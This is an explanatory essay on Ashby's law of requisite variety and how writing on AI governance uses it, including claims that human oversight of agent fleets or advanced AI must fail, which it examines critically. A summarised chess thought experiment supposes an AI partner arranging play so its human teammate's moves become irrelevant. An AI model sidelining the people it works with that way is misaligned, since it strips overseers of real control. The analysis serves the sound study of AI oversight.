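# How Writing on AI Ethics and Governance Uses Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety

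## What does Ashby's law say, and when does it apply?

The law of requisite variety is a theorem that sets an upper limit on how far a regulator with a given number of responses can narrow the range of outcomes. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, published it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on the then-new study of control and communication in machines and living things. "Variety" means the number of distinct states or moves in a set, often given as a base-2 logarithm, in bits. Writers on AI now cite the law for much bigger claims about who or what could keep AI systems in check and how complicated the rules for them must be. Whether it supports those claims depends on conditions that Ashby spelled out but that the popular slogan, "only variety can destroy variety", leaves out.

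Ashby came to the subject from biology. An animal stays alive as long as certain quantities, such as its temperature and blood volume, stay within limits. He called these the essential variables (E). The world keeps producing disturbances (D) that would push these variables outside their limits if unchecked. The regulator (R) is whatever chooses a response to each disturbance to keep them within limits, and the acceptable set is the outcomes that count as good enough. In his example of a water bath with a thermostat, E is the water temperature, the acceptable set is everything between 36 and 37°C, and D includes draughts and cold objects dropped into the bath. "Regulation" in this sense means keeping E inside the acceptable set. It is not directly about passing laws, though much of the writing on AI switches between the two meanings.

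Ashby asked how much regulation a given regulator could achieve at most. He wanted an answer that would hold for a thermostat, an automatic pilot and a brain.

### The game

Ashby set biology aside and described a game. Two players, D and R, can both see a table of letters. D picks a row first, and R, who has seen D's choice, then picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R is trying to get a particular letter.

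How well R can do depends on the table. Ashby's first table has three rows and three columns, each row contains each of three letters once, and R can force any letter. In a later table, one possible target letter doesn't appear at all, so R always loses when that letter is the target.

In terms of regulation, the rows are disturbances and the columns are responses. The table (T) is the fixed rule by which the world turns a disturbance and a response into an outcome, which is the value of E. A strategy for R assigns exactly one response to each disturbance. R has an advantage because it moves second, after seeing D's choice.

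Ashby argued that this simple game covers more real cases than it seems to, because a single "move" by D can have many parts. A cyclist dealing with traffic and gusts at once faces one combined disturbance, and a railway signalman faces one made up of the whole pattern of arriving trains. The number of possible disturbances therefore grows quickly. Ten dangers, each either present or absent, make 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, different disturbances (10 bits).

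### Nine disturbances and three responses

Ashby proves the law using the following table. The italic letters are outcomes, and the order of the columns does not matter. The upright letters r, c, k and a in the formulas below are numbers.

| D's move | R plays γ | R plays β | R plays α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *k* | *f* | *f* |
| 2 | *f* | *e* | *k* |
| 3 | *a* | *k* | *m* |
| 4 | *b* | *b* | *b* |
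| 5 | *c* | *q* | *c* |
| 6 | *m* | *h* | *h* |
| 7 | *d* | *d* | *j* |
| 8 | *j* | *p* | *a* |
| 9 | *h* | *n* | *l* |

The simplest form of the law assumes that no letter occurs twice in the same column. If R always plays the same column, nine different disturbances therefore produce nine different outcomes, so any reduction in the variety of outcomes has to come from R changing its move.

R may want as few different outcomes as possible. Each outcome's letter can appear at most once in each of the three columns, so one outcome can cover at most three of D's nine moves. R therefore needs at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes to cover all nine. By the same argument, R needs at least r/c outcomes when the table has r rows and c columns.

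Ashby's own proof goes through the table row by row. To keep the outcome the same, R must choose a new column for each row, so once R has used every column, the next row must produce a different outcome. With two moves, R can reduce the variety of outcomes to no less than half of D's, and with three moves, to no less than a third.

R cannot actually reach the minimum of three kinds of outcome in this table. No two of rows 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7 share a letter, so those five disturbances force five different outcomes. R can keep the total to five by choosing *k* for the first three rows, *b* for the fourth, *c* for the fifth, *h* for the sixth and ninth, and *j* for the seventh and eighth. Ashby's proof allows for this, since he asks only what the least possible variety would be if everything fell as favourably as it could. His bound rules out fewer than three outcomes but doesn't guarantee that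 R can get down to three.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Write V_D for the variety of the disturbances, V_R for that of R's moves and V_O for that of the outcomes, all in bits. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

For the table above, subtracting 1.585 bits from 3.170 bits leaves a minimum of 1.585 bits, which is again three outcomes. Readers may find the law stated elsewhere with the inequality reversed. Ryan's otherwise careful *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) gives it as V_O ≤ V_D − V_R, which would make the law a guarantee of success.

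### Shells and wide targets

Regulation is usually easier than in the nine-row table, because one defence can often handle many different disturbances. Ashby contrasts a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to nearly nothing without any particular action by the tortoise. The fencer wears no armour and has to watch each thrust and meet it with the right parry. The law in its simplest form describes cases like the fencer's, where the regulator has no passive protection and must match its response to the disturbance.

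To bring the shell in, Ashby drops the condition on the columns and lets each outcome appear k times in a column. This is passive blocking: the narrowing that the table gives even when R never changes its move. One outcome can now take care of up to k rows in each column, and so k·c rows altogether, which lowers the minimum number of outcomes to r/(k·c). In bits,

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R.

The book prints the last term as "log V_R". That must be a slip, since, according to the next sentence, the varieties are already logarithms. If we write K for log k, the law becomes V_O ≥ V_D − K − V_R. The bound still holds if the repeats are uneven, provided k is the largest number of times any outcome occurs in any column.

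An earlier table in the same chapter shows the effect. It has five rows for D's moves and four columns for R's, and the target letter fills four of the five cells in the third column. R can therefore hit the target against four of D's moves by choosing that column without knowing which of them D has made. Only the remaining move requires a different reply. In an exercise, Ashby asks how R could simplify its play if D never made that move. The answer is that R could ignore D's moves and always choose the third column.

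In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, the cyberneticians Heylighen and Joslyn write that the most commonly quoted version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, ignores K and "does not hold in general". Their example is a bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison. It can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment because blind movement is normally enough to bring it somewhere favourable. The bacterium is a counterexample to the commonly quoted version but not to Ashby's inequality, where K would be large.

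The size of the target matters as well. The game has one winning letter, but a real acceptable set may have a great many members, and Ashby allows for that when he defines it. The consequence takes one more line of algebra. Let a be the number of acceptable outcomes. R succeeds only if every outcome that occurs is among those a, and at least r/(k·c) different outcomes must occur, so a can be no smaller than r/(k·c). Rearranged, this gives the number of moves that R needs:

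c ≥ r/(k·a).

With a thousand disturbances, a hundred acceptable outcomes and no passive blocking, R needs at least ten moves. If the table blocks tenfold (k = 10), the minimum falls to one move, and the law no longer requires active regulation. For the five-row table, the formula gives 5/(4·1) = 1.25, so R needs at least two moves, and two are enough.

The popular version of the law is the special case in which k and a both equal 1. Then c must be at least r, which means one response for each disturbance. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) states the law in this form, requiring a distinct behaviour of the system for each distinct behaviour of its environment. This version fits some situations, such as Ashby's example of a press photographer. The photographer has twenty subjects that differ in distance and light and wants all the negatives equally dense and sharp,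 so the camera needs at least twenty settings. If the editor accepted four grades of negative, the minimum would fall to five.

The same slack can be counted in different ways, but only one should be used at a time. The water bath's acceptable temperatures can count as many outcomes (36.1°C, 36.2°C and so on) or as a single outcome called "fine". Treating them as one outcome makes a equal to 1 but raises k to match, because "fine" appears more often in each column, so the product k·a stays the same. Ryan instead merges rows, counting two disturbances as one if the same response counters both. Ryan remarks in a footnote that this way of counting "does a lot of the work" in the law, and calls it the key assumption behind any real application. Using two methods at once counts the same slack twice and makes R's job look easier than it is, while using none reduces the law to the slogan.

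### Moves that carry information

The argument so far assumes that R sees D's move perfectly. Ashby's second proof, which he marks as optional reading, drops that assumption and is probably more useful for judging applications.

It replaces counts with entropy, the measure of average uncertainty that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced. For equally likely states, entropy is just the logarithm of their number; if some states are rarer than others, it is lower. Write H(D) for the entropy of the disturbances, and H(D|R) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for someone who knows R's move. The no-repeats condition now becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): once R's move is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. From there Ashby derives a lower limit on the entropy of the outcomes, which Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum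 Cybernetics*, write as

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R) + H(R|D),

with O in place of E for the outcome. A short proof runs as follows. Knowing R's move cannot, on average, make the outcome more uncertain, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R). By the condition, H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). And H(D|R) equals H(D) less whatever R's move reveals about D. That last quantity is H(R) − H(R|D), the mutual information between regulator and disturbance, as Girolami and colleagues point out. So the most that R can take off the entropy of the outcomes is the information that its moves carry about the disturbance. Passive blocking lowers the floor by a further K, as before.

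When R always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H(R|D) is zero and all of R's variety lowers the floor on outcome entropy. None of it does if R's moves are independent of the disturbance, because the mutual information is then zero. For example, if D's nine moves in the nine-row table are equally likely and R chooses its column by rolling a die, R has its full 1.585 bits of variety, but the floor stays at 3.170 bits. The actual entropy is even higher, at about 3.68 bits, because fourteen different letters turn up. If R had always chosen the same column, there would have been only nine. Having many responses doesn't help a regulator that cannot tell the disturbances apart. A regulator with a thousand moves and a sensor that reports only "odd" or "even" can remove at most one bit.

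Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* later reached the same result in physics. It compares a controller that acts blind with one that first observes the system. The first theorem is that a blind controller can't do better by mixing its moves at random than by using the best single move. The second is that each bit of information the controller gathers lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what it could have removed blind. For example, suppose a system has two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and the controller can either leave the state alone or flip it. If the controller doesn't look, neither action reduces the uncertainty. If it looks, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends at 0, and the one bit gathered has removed one bit of entropy.

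Some actions reduce uncertainty even when the controller doesn't observe the system. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd distinguish actions that only rearrange the states from actions that send many states to fewer. They compare blind control to a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. This seems to be the same idea as Ashby's tortoise shell in different mathematics, except that here the controller acts on the state of the system itself and there is no separate source of disturbance.

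Ashby had also noticed the connection with communication, though only after he found the law, as he relates in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991). In Shannon's Theorem 10, a second channel carries corrections to a noisy message, and the amount of noise they can remove is limited by how much information that channel can carry. Ashby treats the noise as the disturbance and the correction channel as the regulator, R. The "message" has zero entropy because the regulator is meant to deliver constancy. He concludes that the amount of information R can carry as a channel sets an upper limit on how much it can regulate.

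In one of Ashby's exercises, a general's control over a battle is limited both by the information he receives and by the orders he can send. The enemy has ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. The general's ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, which comes to 576,000 bits a day. His orders go out at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. He therefore cannot achieve complete regulation, and better signallers alone would not be enough, because his orders would still carry too few bits. A general who cares only about winning does not need complete regulation, though, because most of the ten million bits are presumably details of enemy movement that make no difference to who wins.

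### What the law leaves out

The law gives a necessary condition for control, not a sufficient one. In the nine-row table above, R could not get below five outcomes, although the bound was three. Worse, R might have a million columns and no cell containing the target, or it might hold the outcome perfectly steady at the wrong value. A thermostat that locks the bath at 90°C has reduced the variety of outcomes to zero. This is why Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control, and Girolami and colleagues add that entropy does not measure which state the system ends up in. The target is set by whoever gives R its orders, whom Ashby calls the controller, C.

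A count of moves also leaves out their strength. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that Ashby's law ignores the scale at which information applies, and proposes a version that includes it. For example, a desk fan with a thousand settings still cannot counteract a gale. Ashby's table partly answers this objection, because the row for "gale" would hold no acceptable outcome in any column. But the fan's weakness would not appear in c, the number of moves, and people who cite the law usually cite it for c.

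The law also doesn't account for how hard it is to choose a response. R needs a rule that assigns a response to each disturbance, but the theorem doesn't depend on how R works out that response. Two regulators might each face nine disturbances and have nine responses. One reads the right response off a card, while the other has one second to solve a hard mathematical problem each time. Their varieties are equal, so the same bound applies to both, although the second may well be impossible to build. Ashby left the regulator's machinery to his next chapter.

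The table, too, is fixed throughout. Ashby describes it as "the hard external world", together with anything internal that the would-be regulator has to take for granted. If someone changes the table, any minimum worked out from the old one no longer applies. Armour, for example, gives a fencer no new parries, but it raises k, so fewer parries are enough. Where the disturbance ends and the table begins is also partly a matter of choice, and Ashby tells his readers to redraw the boundary if their first attempt does not fit the scheme.

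Ryan notes that, despite its name, the law is a mathematical theorem, not a law of physics. Ashby made the same point by comparing it to the "theorem" that four objects can form a square and three cannot. He wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment" and that no new device or circuit could overthrow it. He granted that it was trite in simple cases but expected it to be of real use in very large systems, where intuition fails. The theorem is certain, but describing a thermostat, a government or an AI system as a table with a particular number of rows and columns is an empirical claim that may be wrong. The law excludes success only where r is larger than c·k·a, so a writer who says that it rules something out needs some reason, even a rough one, to think r is that large.

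## What do writers on AI use the law to argue?

Ashby himself made the first big extension of the law, applying it to a dictator's control over a country. Shortly after the example of the photographer and his twenty subjects, he argues that, as far as regulation went, Hitler's control over Germany "amounted to just 1 man-power, and no more," although people commonly said it was total.

As with the general and his signallers, one man can take in and send out only so many messages in a day. But Ashby doesn't say which quantities the dictator was trying to keep within limits, how many disturbances threatened them, or how much passive blocking came from fear and habit. He also counts the dictator as the whole regulator. If thousands of officials look out for trouble and deal with it as the dictator would want, they are part of R too, and R has much more than one man's capacity. Ashby knew about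 this possibility, because he promises in his preface to show how hierarchies of regulators can amplify regulation, the subject of his last chapter.

Ashby adds that whether the statement is true "must be tested by the future". A few pages earlier he had insisted that the law does not depend on experiment, so he presumably meant that the future could test his description of Germany as a game in which one man is R. Writers on AI make the same kind of assumption when they describe a company, a state or a machine as one of the players, and not all of them warn that the description needs testing.

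### From management to AI

Much of this writing draws on the law through the work of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics to firms and governments from the 1950s on. His viable system model describes an organisation as a set of layers. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), a paper on AI agents in a factory-building video game, summarises the model. The units in the lowest layer act in the world, and each needs only enough variety for its own job. A higher layer plans how the whole organisation should adapt.

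The people at the top still face far more events than they can handle one by one. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes Beer's answer as attenuating the variety coming up and amplifying the variety going down. Replacing individual invoices with a monthly summary attenuates variety, while giving staff the authority to act amplifies it. In Ashby's terms, amplification raises c, the number of moves, and attenuation lowers r, the number of disturbances, by treating several disturbances as one. Attenuation works if those disturbances all require the same response. Otherwise, the summary leaves out information that R needs.

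Beer tried his ideas on a national scale in Chile in the 1970s with Cybersyn, a project that monitored the economy for Salvador Allende's government. *A machine-learning software-systems approach to capture social, regulatory, governance, and climate problems* (2020) discusses Cybersyn in relation to policy advice from AI. It suggests applying Beer's model to people who rewrite state policy to suit their own opportunities.

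The law also spread through organisation theory and the study of public policy. The reference list of *Exploring Core and Periphery Precepts in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes McKelvey on organisations and their environments, and Ostrom's essay "Designing complexity to govern complexity". In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, Berrisford (2019) calls applying the law to institutions, "if not whole nations", arguably "more art than science".

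By 2026 the organisations under discussion included the companies that build AI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) uses Beer's model to suggest that some AI systems may be approaching general intelligence in limited domains while the organisations around them remain "structurally non-viable". It tests whether an organisation can arrange variety fast enough and at the right level, and puts less emphasis on measuring how much raw variety the organisation can absorb. Ashby's inequality compares only amounts of variety, so this is a different test, though it may well be a good one for a company.

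### Five families of claim

Telukunta and colleagues come closest to arguing that "only AI can regulate AI". They write about companies running fleets of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that the variety of the agents' behaviour multiplies with every added agent, tool and degree of autonomy, while a human being's stays fixed, so unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". They connect this to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to understand, intervene in and override high-risk systems. They do not say that only AI could do the overseeing. Their remedies include AI-assisted supervision, but also tiered escalation and sending people only the exceptional cases.

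Yampolskiy (2020) goes further and argues, with evidence from several fields, that no one can fully control advanced AI. Janssen (2026) makes a more modest claim about matching in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a report on what kinds of record could prove that someone oversaw an AI agent properly. Because agents choose their paths while running, they keep producing new behaviour after a one-off audit, so Janssen calls such an audit "in the wrong class" if it is the only oversight.

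In ethics, Aliman and Kester (2019) argue that an AI's utility function must reflect the variety of human moral intuitions. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Mick Ashby makes requisite variety one of nine conditions for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. The last family of arguments is about what makes an AI good at its job. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive design principles for AI agents from classical cybernetics and conclude from the law that an agent's capability depends on how many states it covers.

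The table lists one example of each. "Implied" marks a role that the claim seems to need but the example leaves unnamed or unclear.

| Claim | Typical wording | Example | D | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI can regulate AI | Unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially" | Telukunta and colleagues, August 2026 | Behaviour of a fleet of agents | Human overseers and their tools | Not given |
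| Complex AI cannot be regulated | "Advanced AI can't be fully controlled" | Yampolskiy, July 2020 | Behaviour of an advanced AI (implied) | Its human controllers (implied) | Not given |
| Regulation must match AI's complexity | A one-off audit is "in the wrong class" for a fleet of agents | Janssen, July 2026 | Paths that agents choose while running | The oversight system | Not given |
| Ethical AI needs the variety of human morality | A utility function must reflect the variety of human moral intuitions | Aliman and Kester, 2019 | Situations that call for moral judgement (implied) | The AI's utility function (implied) | Not given |
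| More capable means more variety | Capability is "a function of state-space coverage" | Wang and colleagues, May 2026 | The agent's environment | The AI agent | Not given |

The AI is the source of disturbance in the table's first three rows and the regulator in the last two. More variety in the AI makes regulation harder in the first case and, other things equal, easier in the second, so a conclusion drawn from one group of rows doesn't automatically apply to the other.

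The last column matters more because the passive blocking k comes from T, and the number of acceptable outcomes a depends on how E is defined. Without T and E, the bound c ≥ r/(k·a) has two unknowns even if someone has counted the disturbances. Janssen does at least discuss E, writing that a legal condition can serve as an essential variable only if someone can measure it, sense it through a channel, apply a decision rule to it and intervene.

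### How the law changes in the retelling

The wording of the law also varies between works. In Janssen's version, which is among the most careful, a regulator can hold an essential variable in range only if its effective variety can match "the variety that must be compensated". The words "must be compensated" allow for the tortoise's shell and for a wide target, because a disturbance that does no harm doesn't need compensating.

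Wang and colleagues define variety, V, as the logarithm of a system's number of distinguishable states. Their first theorem is that complete control of a system E by a regulator R requires V(R) ≥ V(E), and that the variety left after regulation is at least V(E) − V(R). (Their E is the environment, not Ashby's essential variable.) The theorem has no equivalent of Ashby's condition that no outcome occurs twice in a column, and it is false without that condition.

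Ashby's own five-row table is a counterexample to the theorem. A regulator with two moves has 1 bit of variety and D has 2.32, so by the theorem complete control is impossible and at least 1.32 bits of variety should remain. But two moves are enough to hit the target every time in this table, so no variety remains.

The theorem still fails if "complete control" means that R can produce any outcome on request, not just hit one target. Suppose D picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000, R picks 0 or 1, and the outcome is whether their sum is odd or even. R can force either result with two moves, although D has a thousand.

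The same definition counts "states" where Ashby counts responses. A thermostat that stores a million past readings has an enormous number of internal states but only two responses, heater on and heater off. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a paper about language models that judge other models' output, avoids most of this problem by counting only the distinct states the regulator has "to respond with". Wang and colleagues later partly fix the problem by splitting an agent's variety into the outputs it can produce and the internal states it can represent. They require the smaller of the two to be at least as great as the variety of the environment. This is closer to Ashby's channel, which also needs both information about D and responses that use it. But the requirement still covers the whole environment. They then recommend that agents work in a compressed, "task-relevant" part of their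 own state space, which seems to concede that much of the environment's variety doesn't matter to the task.

Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, stay closer to the original. They compare the regulator's outputs with the environment's other inputs, and they include a function that turns each pair into an outcome, which is Ashby's T. Their variety is Shannon entropy. But they write the law as an equation:

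min V_Z = max{V_X − V_Y, 0}

Here Z stands for the outcomes, X for the environment's other inputs and Y for the regulator's outputs. Ashby proved only that the outcomes can't have less variety than the difference between X's and Y's. In his nine-row table, with D's moves equally likely, the equation gives a minimum of 1.585 bits, but the best possible strategy leaves five outcomes and an entropy of about 2.20 bits. In the five-row table, the equation's minimum is too high. It is 1.32 bits even if R's two moves count as a full bit, and the true minimum is zero. The first error comes from treating a lower bound as achievable, and the second from dropping the no-repeat condition.

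Ashby may be partly to blame for the first. He proves that V_O cannot be less than V_D − V_R, then immediately writes that its minimum "is" V_D − V_R. He had warned a page earlier that he was assuming everything fell as favourably as possible, but a reader who takes only the formula will miss that assumption.

A stranger version appears in *The CASE Framework*. Telukunta and colleagues state the law in prose as a match between responses and disturbances, which is the popular version. Then they write that oversight capacity must satisfy

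H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agents' behaviour and O the oversight system. The right-hand side is the mutual information between the two, and mutual information can never exceed the entropy of either variable. So the inequality holds for any A and O whatsoever. It holds if A is tomorrow's weather and O is a coin toss. It holds for a single supervisor with a stop button and a fleet of ten thousand agents. No oversight system could fail this test.

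This version of the law omits the outcome. Ashby's version, with passive blocking included, would be H(E) ≥ H(A|O) − K. The uncertainty about the outcome, H(E), is at least the uncertainty that remains about the agents' behaviour once the overseers' move is known, H(A|O), minus the amount the table blocks, K.

Telukunta and colleagues have a second inequality that can fail: V_human × G ≥ V_agents, where G is the gain from triage, summaries, escalation and similar aids. It doesn't follow from the first. It is the popular version of the law with a multiplier added, and the multiplier's effect depends on the units. If G is 2, ten possible responses become equivalent to twenty when variety is a count, but to a hundred when it is measured in bits. This matters because they want companies to certify their oversight with this inequality and to treat any shortfall as a "hard deployment blocker".

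A looser substitution replaces variety with "complexity". According to the Factorio paper, systems need enough internal complexity to handle the complexity of outside disruptions, and some writers speak of a separate law of requisite complexity. Ashby's theorem compares numbers of moves, whereas complexity can mean number of parts, tangled interactions or length of description. A complex neural network with billions of parameters has only two moves if all it does is open and close one valve, while a simple panel of twenty on-off switches has more than a million settings.

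Finally, writers sometimes treat a necessary condition as a sufficient one. Telukunta and colleagues call their second inequality the condition "under which such oversight is genuine rather than ceremonial", as if meeting it were enough. They also require the overseers to have a model of the agents, citing the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which often appears alongside the law in this literature. But a well-informed overseer with many possible responses may still choose the wrong ones. Mick Ashby is more careful and claims sufficiency only for all nine of his conditions together. That claim would need its own proof, because the law establishes only that requisite variety is necessary.

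### How to judge an appeal to the law

An author who misstates the law by quoting the slogan may still have a case to which the law applies, so the misstatement doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. A claim may follow from the law, follow only with a further premise, be an analogy, or confuse variety with something else. Four questions help to decide which.

One test of an argument from the law is whether it makes clear who or what is D, R and T, which quantity is E, and which values of E are acceptable. A reader can sometimes fill in a missing role without much doubt, but if several assignments are equally plausible and give different answers, the argument is only an analogy. An analogy may still be useful, since it can help a manager notice, without any calculation, that every decision waits for the same overworked person. Janssen describes his use of the law as "an application, not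 an information-theoretic proof". In an appendix that grades his own claims, he gives the one about audits a C, meaning a defensible but contestable inference.

It also matters whether anyone has counted the variety, at least roughly. Words like "vast" and "combinatorial" describe how many things an AI might do, while r counts the disturbances that could push E out of bounds. One of Ashby's exercises shows how much these two counts can differ. A ship's bridge can order one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Experience shows that this is normally enough for full regulation, and Ashby asks the reader to use that fact to estimate how much disturbance the ship can be facing. The orders carry about 6.3 bits a second, so the disturbances that matter normally come to no more than that, assuming no passive blocking and no slack in what counts as safe.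 The sea has many more states than this, so counting them all would lead to the false conclusion that nobody can steer a ship.

Measurements in AI are rare, but *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* attempts one. It reports a loop in which a language model judges whether an output follows an instruction. The loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the instruction's constraints, +0.042 when it saw 63% of them and +0.048 when it saw them all. The experiment varies what the judge can see but not how many responses it has, so it bears on the information form of the law and doesn't show how many responses a judge needs. The scores suggest that showing the judge the remaining 37% of the constraints helped very little in that setting.

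If the table doesn't meet the conditions for the popular version of the law, the writer needs at least a rough estimate of k and a before calling anything impossible. A claim of impossibility follows from the law if the roles are clear and r is larger than c·k·a. The photographer's claim follows as long as the editor insists on a single grade of negative.

The last question is whether the claim also depends on a further premise, such as "human variety is fixed" or "no one can change the table". If so, the claim follows from the law and the premise together, and any evidence for it has to be evidence for the premise. For example, the claim that the dictator's regulation amounts to one man-power depends on the premise that nobody else's judgement serves his ends. That premise is about how Germany was run, and historians are better placed to check it than cyberneticians.

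Confusing variety with something else is a different kind of mistake, because more counting wouldn't fix it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), for example, claims that a heater too weak to warm a room during a blizzard lacks requisite variety. But the heater's problem is a lack of power, like that of the desk fan in the gale. More settings wouldn't warm the room, but a stronger heater with only an on-off switch might.

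## Is variety the same as intelligence or capability?

The same mistake is harder to spot with intelligence than with heat. In many appeals to the law, the reasoning is that an AI system is more capable than the people overseeing it, so it has more variety than they do, so they can't regulate it. The second step, from variety to regulation, applies Ashby's law and needs the usual conditions about passive blocking and the acceptable set. The first step, from capability to variety, has no basis in the law and depends on a separate assumption that performing tasks well either is a kind of variety or always brings variety with it.

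### The boxed-in queen

A chess thought experiment posted online for discussion shows how easily a writer can equate variety with capability. An AI plays White against a team of a human and a second AI. The human can move only the queen, and only after rolling a six, while the AI partner makes all the other moves. The human has told the partner to put winning above everything else. If the human is a much weaker player, the partner may do best by arranging its own pieces so that the queen has little room. The human still has the formal right to move the queen, but that right becomes less and less useful. The author then cites Ashby's law as suggesting basic limits on human control over more capable systems.

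A reader who had looked up the law asked how it suggests this, having found only the result about the game between D and R, which doesn't mention capability. The reader guessed that the author was treating the AI as the disturbance and a more capable AI as one with more moves, and asked how the author understood capability in terms of variety.

In reply, the author cited Ashby's comparison of a regulator to a correction channel, and his remark that a species survives by blocking disturbances before they reach its genes. In the author's version, the disturbances come from a world full of advanced AIs, and people need a large enough correction channel to protect the mental equivalent of their genes. The author acknowledged that this might seem far from the usual idea of control.

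The reply is a better argument than the original one-line appeal because it identifies D, R and something like E, and uses the information form of the law. But it doesn't answer the reader's last question, because it gives no reason to think that advanced AIs produce more disturbances than crude ones, though they might well do so.

The chess story works without the law. The partner treats the human's queen moves as disturbances and the result of the game as the essential variable. Boxing the queen in raises the passive blocking against the human, because many different queen moves then lead to the same result. Like the tortoise's shell, this blocking means the partner needn't answer the human move for move. The human loses influence because the partner knows which positions make the queen irrelevant, and counting the partner's moves wouldn't reveal that knowledge.

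### Four quantities

The terms "more capable" and "more variety" tend to blur together four properties of a system. The first is the number of internal states, or conditions, it can be in. The second is the number of actions available to it, which is c in Ashby's table when the system is the regulator. The third is how much information its actions carry about the disturbances. The fourth is how often it succeeds at its task.

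| System | Internal states | Available actions | Information about disturbances | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random generator of 1,000-bit strings | As few as two (a tossed coin) | 2 to the power of 1,000 | None | No better than chance |
| Beginner at chess | Very many | All legal moves | Sees the whole board | Usually loses |
| Strong chess engine | Very many | The same legal moves | Sees the whole board | Nearly always wins |
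| Circuit breaker | Two | Two | At most one bit | Excellent at one job |

The random generator has 1,000 bits of variety. Suppose D picks a 1,000-bit string at random and the generator, acting as R, has to produce the same one. It will succeed once in 2^1000 tries on average, the same rate as a machine that prints only zeros. The generator would still score very well on Wang and colleagues' definition of capability.

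Gaining ability can reduce the variety of what someone does. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) gives the example of a child who doodles mathematical symbols and sooner or later writes cos²x + sin²x = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, so specifying it takes about 73 bits if each symbol could be any of 50. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, with their left and right turns read as binary code, produce the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child will just as readily write that the sum is 2. Ashby says that a child who learns some mathematics "becomes not more but less productive: he becomes selective", because he stops writing the wrong versions.

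The generator can also serve as D. An overseer who must cancel every string exactly needs 1,000 bits for each, even though the generator has no intelligence. An overseer who only has to keep the strings from reaching a printer can unplug the cable. The difficulty depends on which outcomes are acceptable, not on how intelligent the generator is.

In chess, a beginner and an engine have the same legal moves in any given position. The beginner's replies may depend on the opponent's moves as closely as the engine's do, so they could carry as much information and still be bad. Ashby notes that a "move" in his game of regulation corresponds to a whole play in chess, so D is everything the opponent does from the opening to the end. The outcome is a win, a draw or a loss, and its entropy is 1.585 bits if all three are equally likely. The outcome varies less as the engine gets stronger. If the engine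 wins 98% of its games, draws 1% and loses 1%, the entropy is about 0.16 bits.

Removing some of a chess player's pieces also reduces its available moves without reducing its skill. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the Leela chess engine was by then beating grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games that it started without a rook. A side without a rook will usually have fewer moves than its opponent. In a later series, described in the project's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026), the engine played humans without its queen, with only a knight as compensation. The humans needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it. The write-up also predicts that the engine's results would get noticeably worse with each minute added to the clock. The extra time would help the human find good moves without adding to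 the legal moves available.

The number of available moves still matters, because a player who is ahead can trade pieces until the engine has few possible replies left, and then check each of them for danger. Ashby also thought chess a misleading test for a mechanical brain, because moving a piece by one square can completely change the value of a position, whereas most natural problems are smoother. That is a reason not to generalise from Leela to AI as a whole, but a single case in which capability and variety differ is enough to refute the claim that they are the same.

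A circuit breaker is the opposite of the random generator. Suppose a circuit can be in a million different load conditions, of which 100,000 are dangerous overloads. The right outcome is power on when the load is safe and off when it isn't. Leaving the breaker closed is right in 900,000 conditions and opening it is right in the rest, so r is 1,000,000, k is 900,000 and a is 1. The formula c ≥ r/(k·a) gives 1.11, so the breaker needs at least two moves, and two are enough. If all the conditions are equally likely, its moves give less than half a bit of information about which one has occurred. The breaker works without distinguishing a short circuit from an overloaded kettle. It would fail in an operating theatre where the power must never go off, because opening would no longer be an acceptable response to an overload.

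Capability can't replace variety either. A brilliant doctor who can answer each caller only "yes" or "no" sends at most one bit per call. If callers need eight different treatments and none can substitute for another, one answer isn't enough. Ashby says that if a regulator's channel capacity is fixed, rearranging its internal parts can't remove this limit.

### Intelligence as selection

Ashby offers the best defence of the inference. In the last chapter of his book, he suggests that what people call intellectual power may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection". Solving a puzzle means selecting one element from a set, such as the right number of apples in a sack. A child who names an object in an intelligence test has to pick the right word out of all the words there are. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so intelligence and variety can both be measured in bits.

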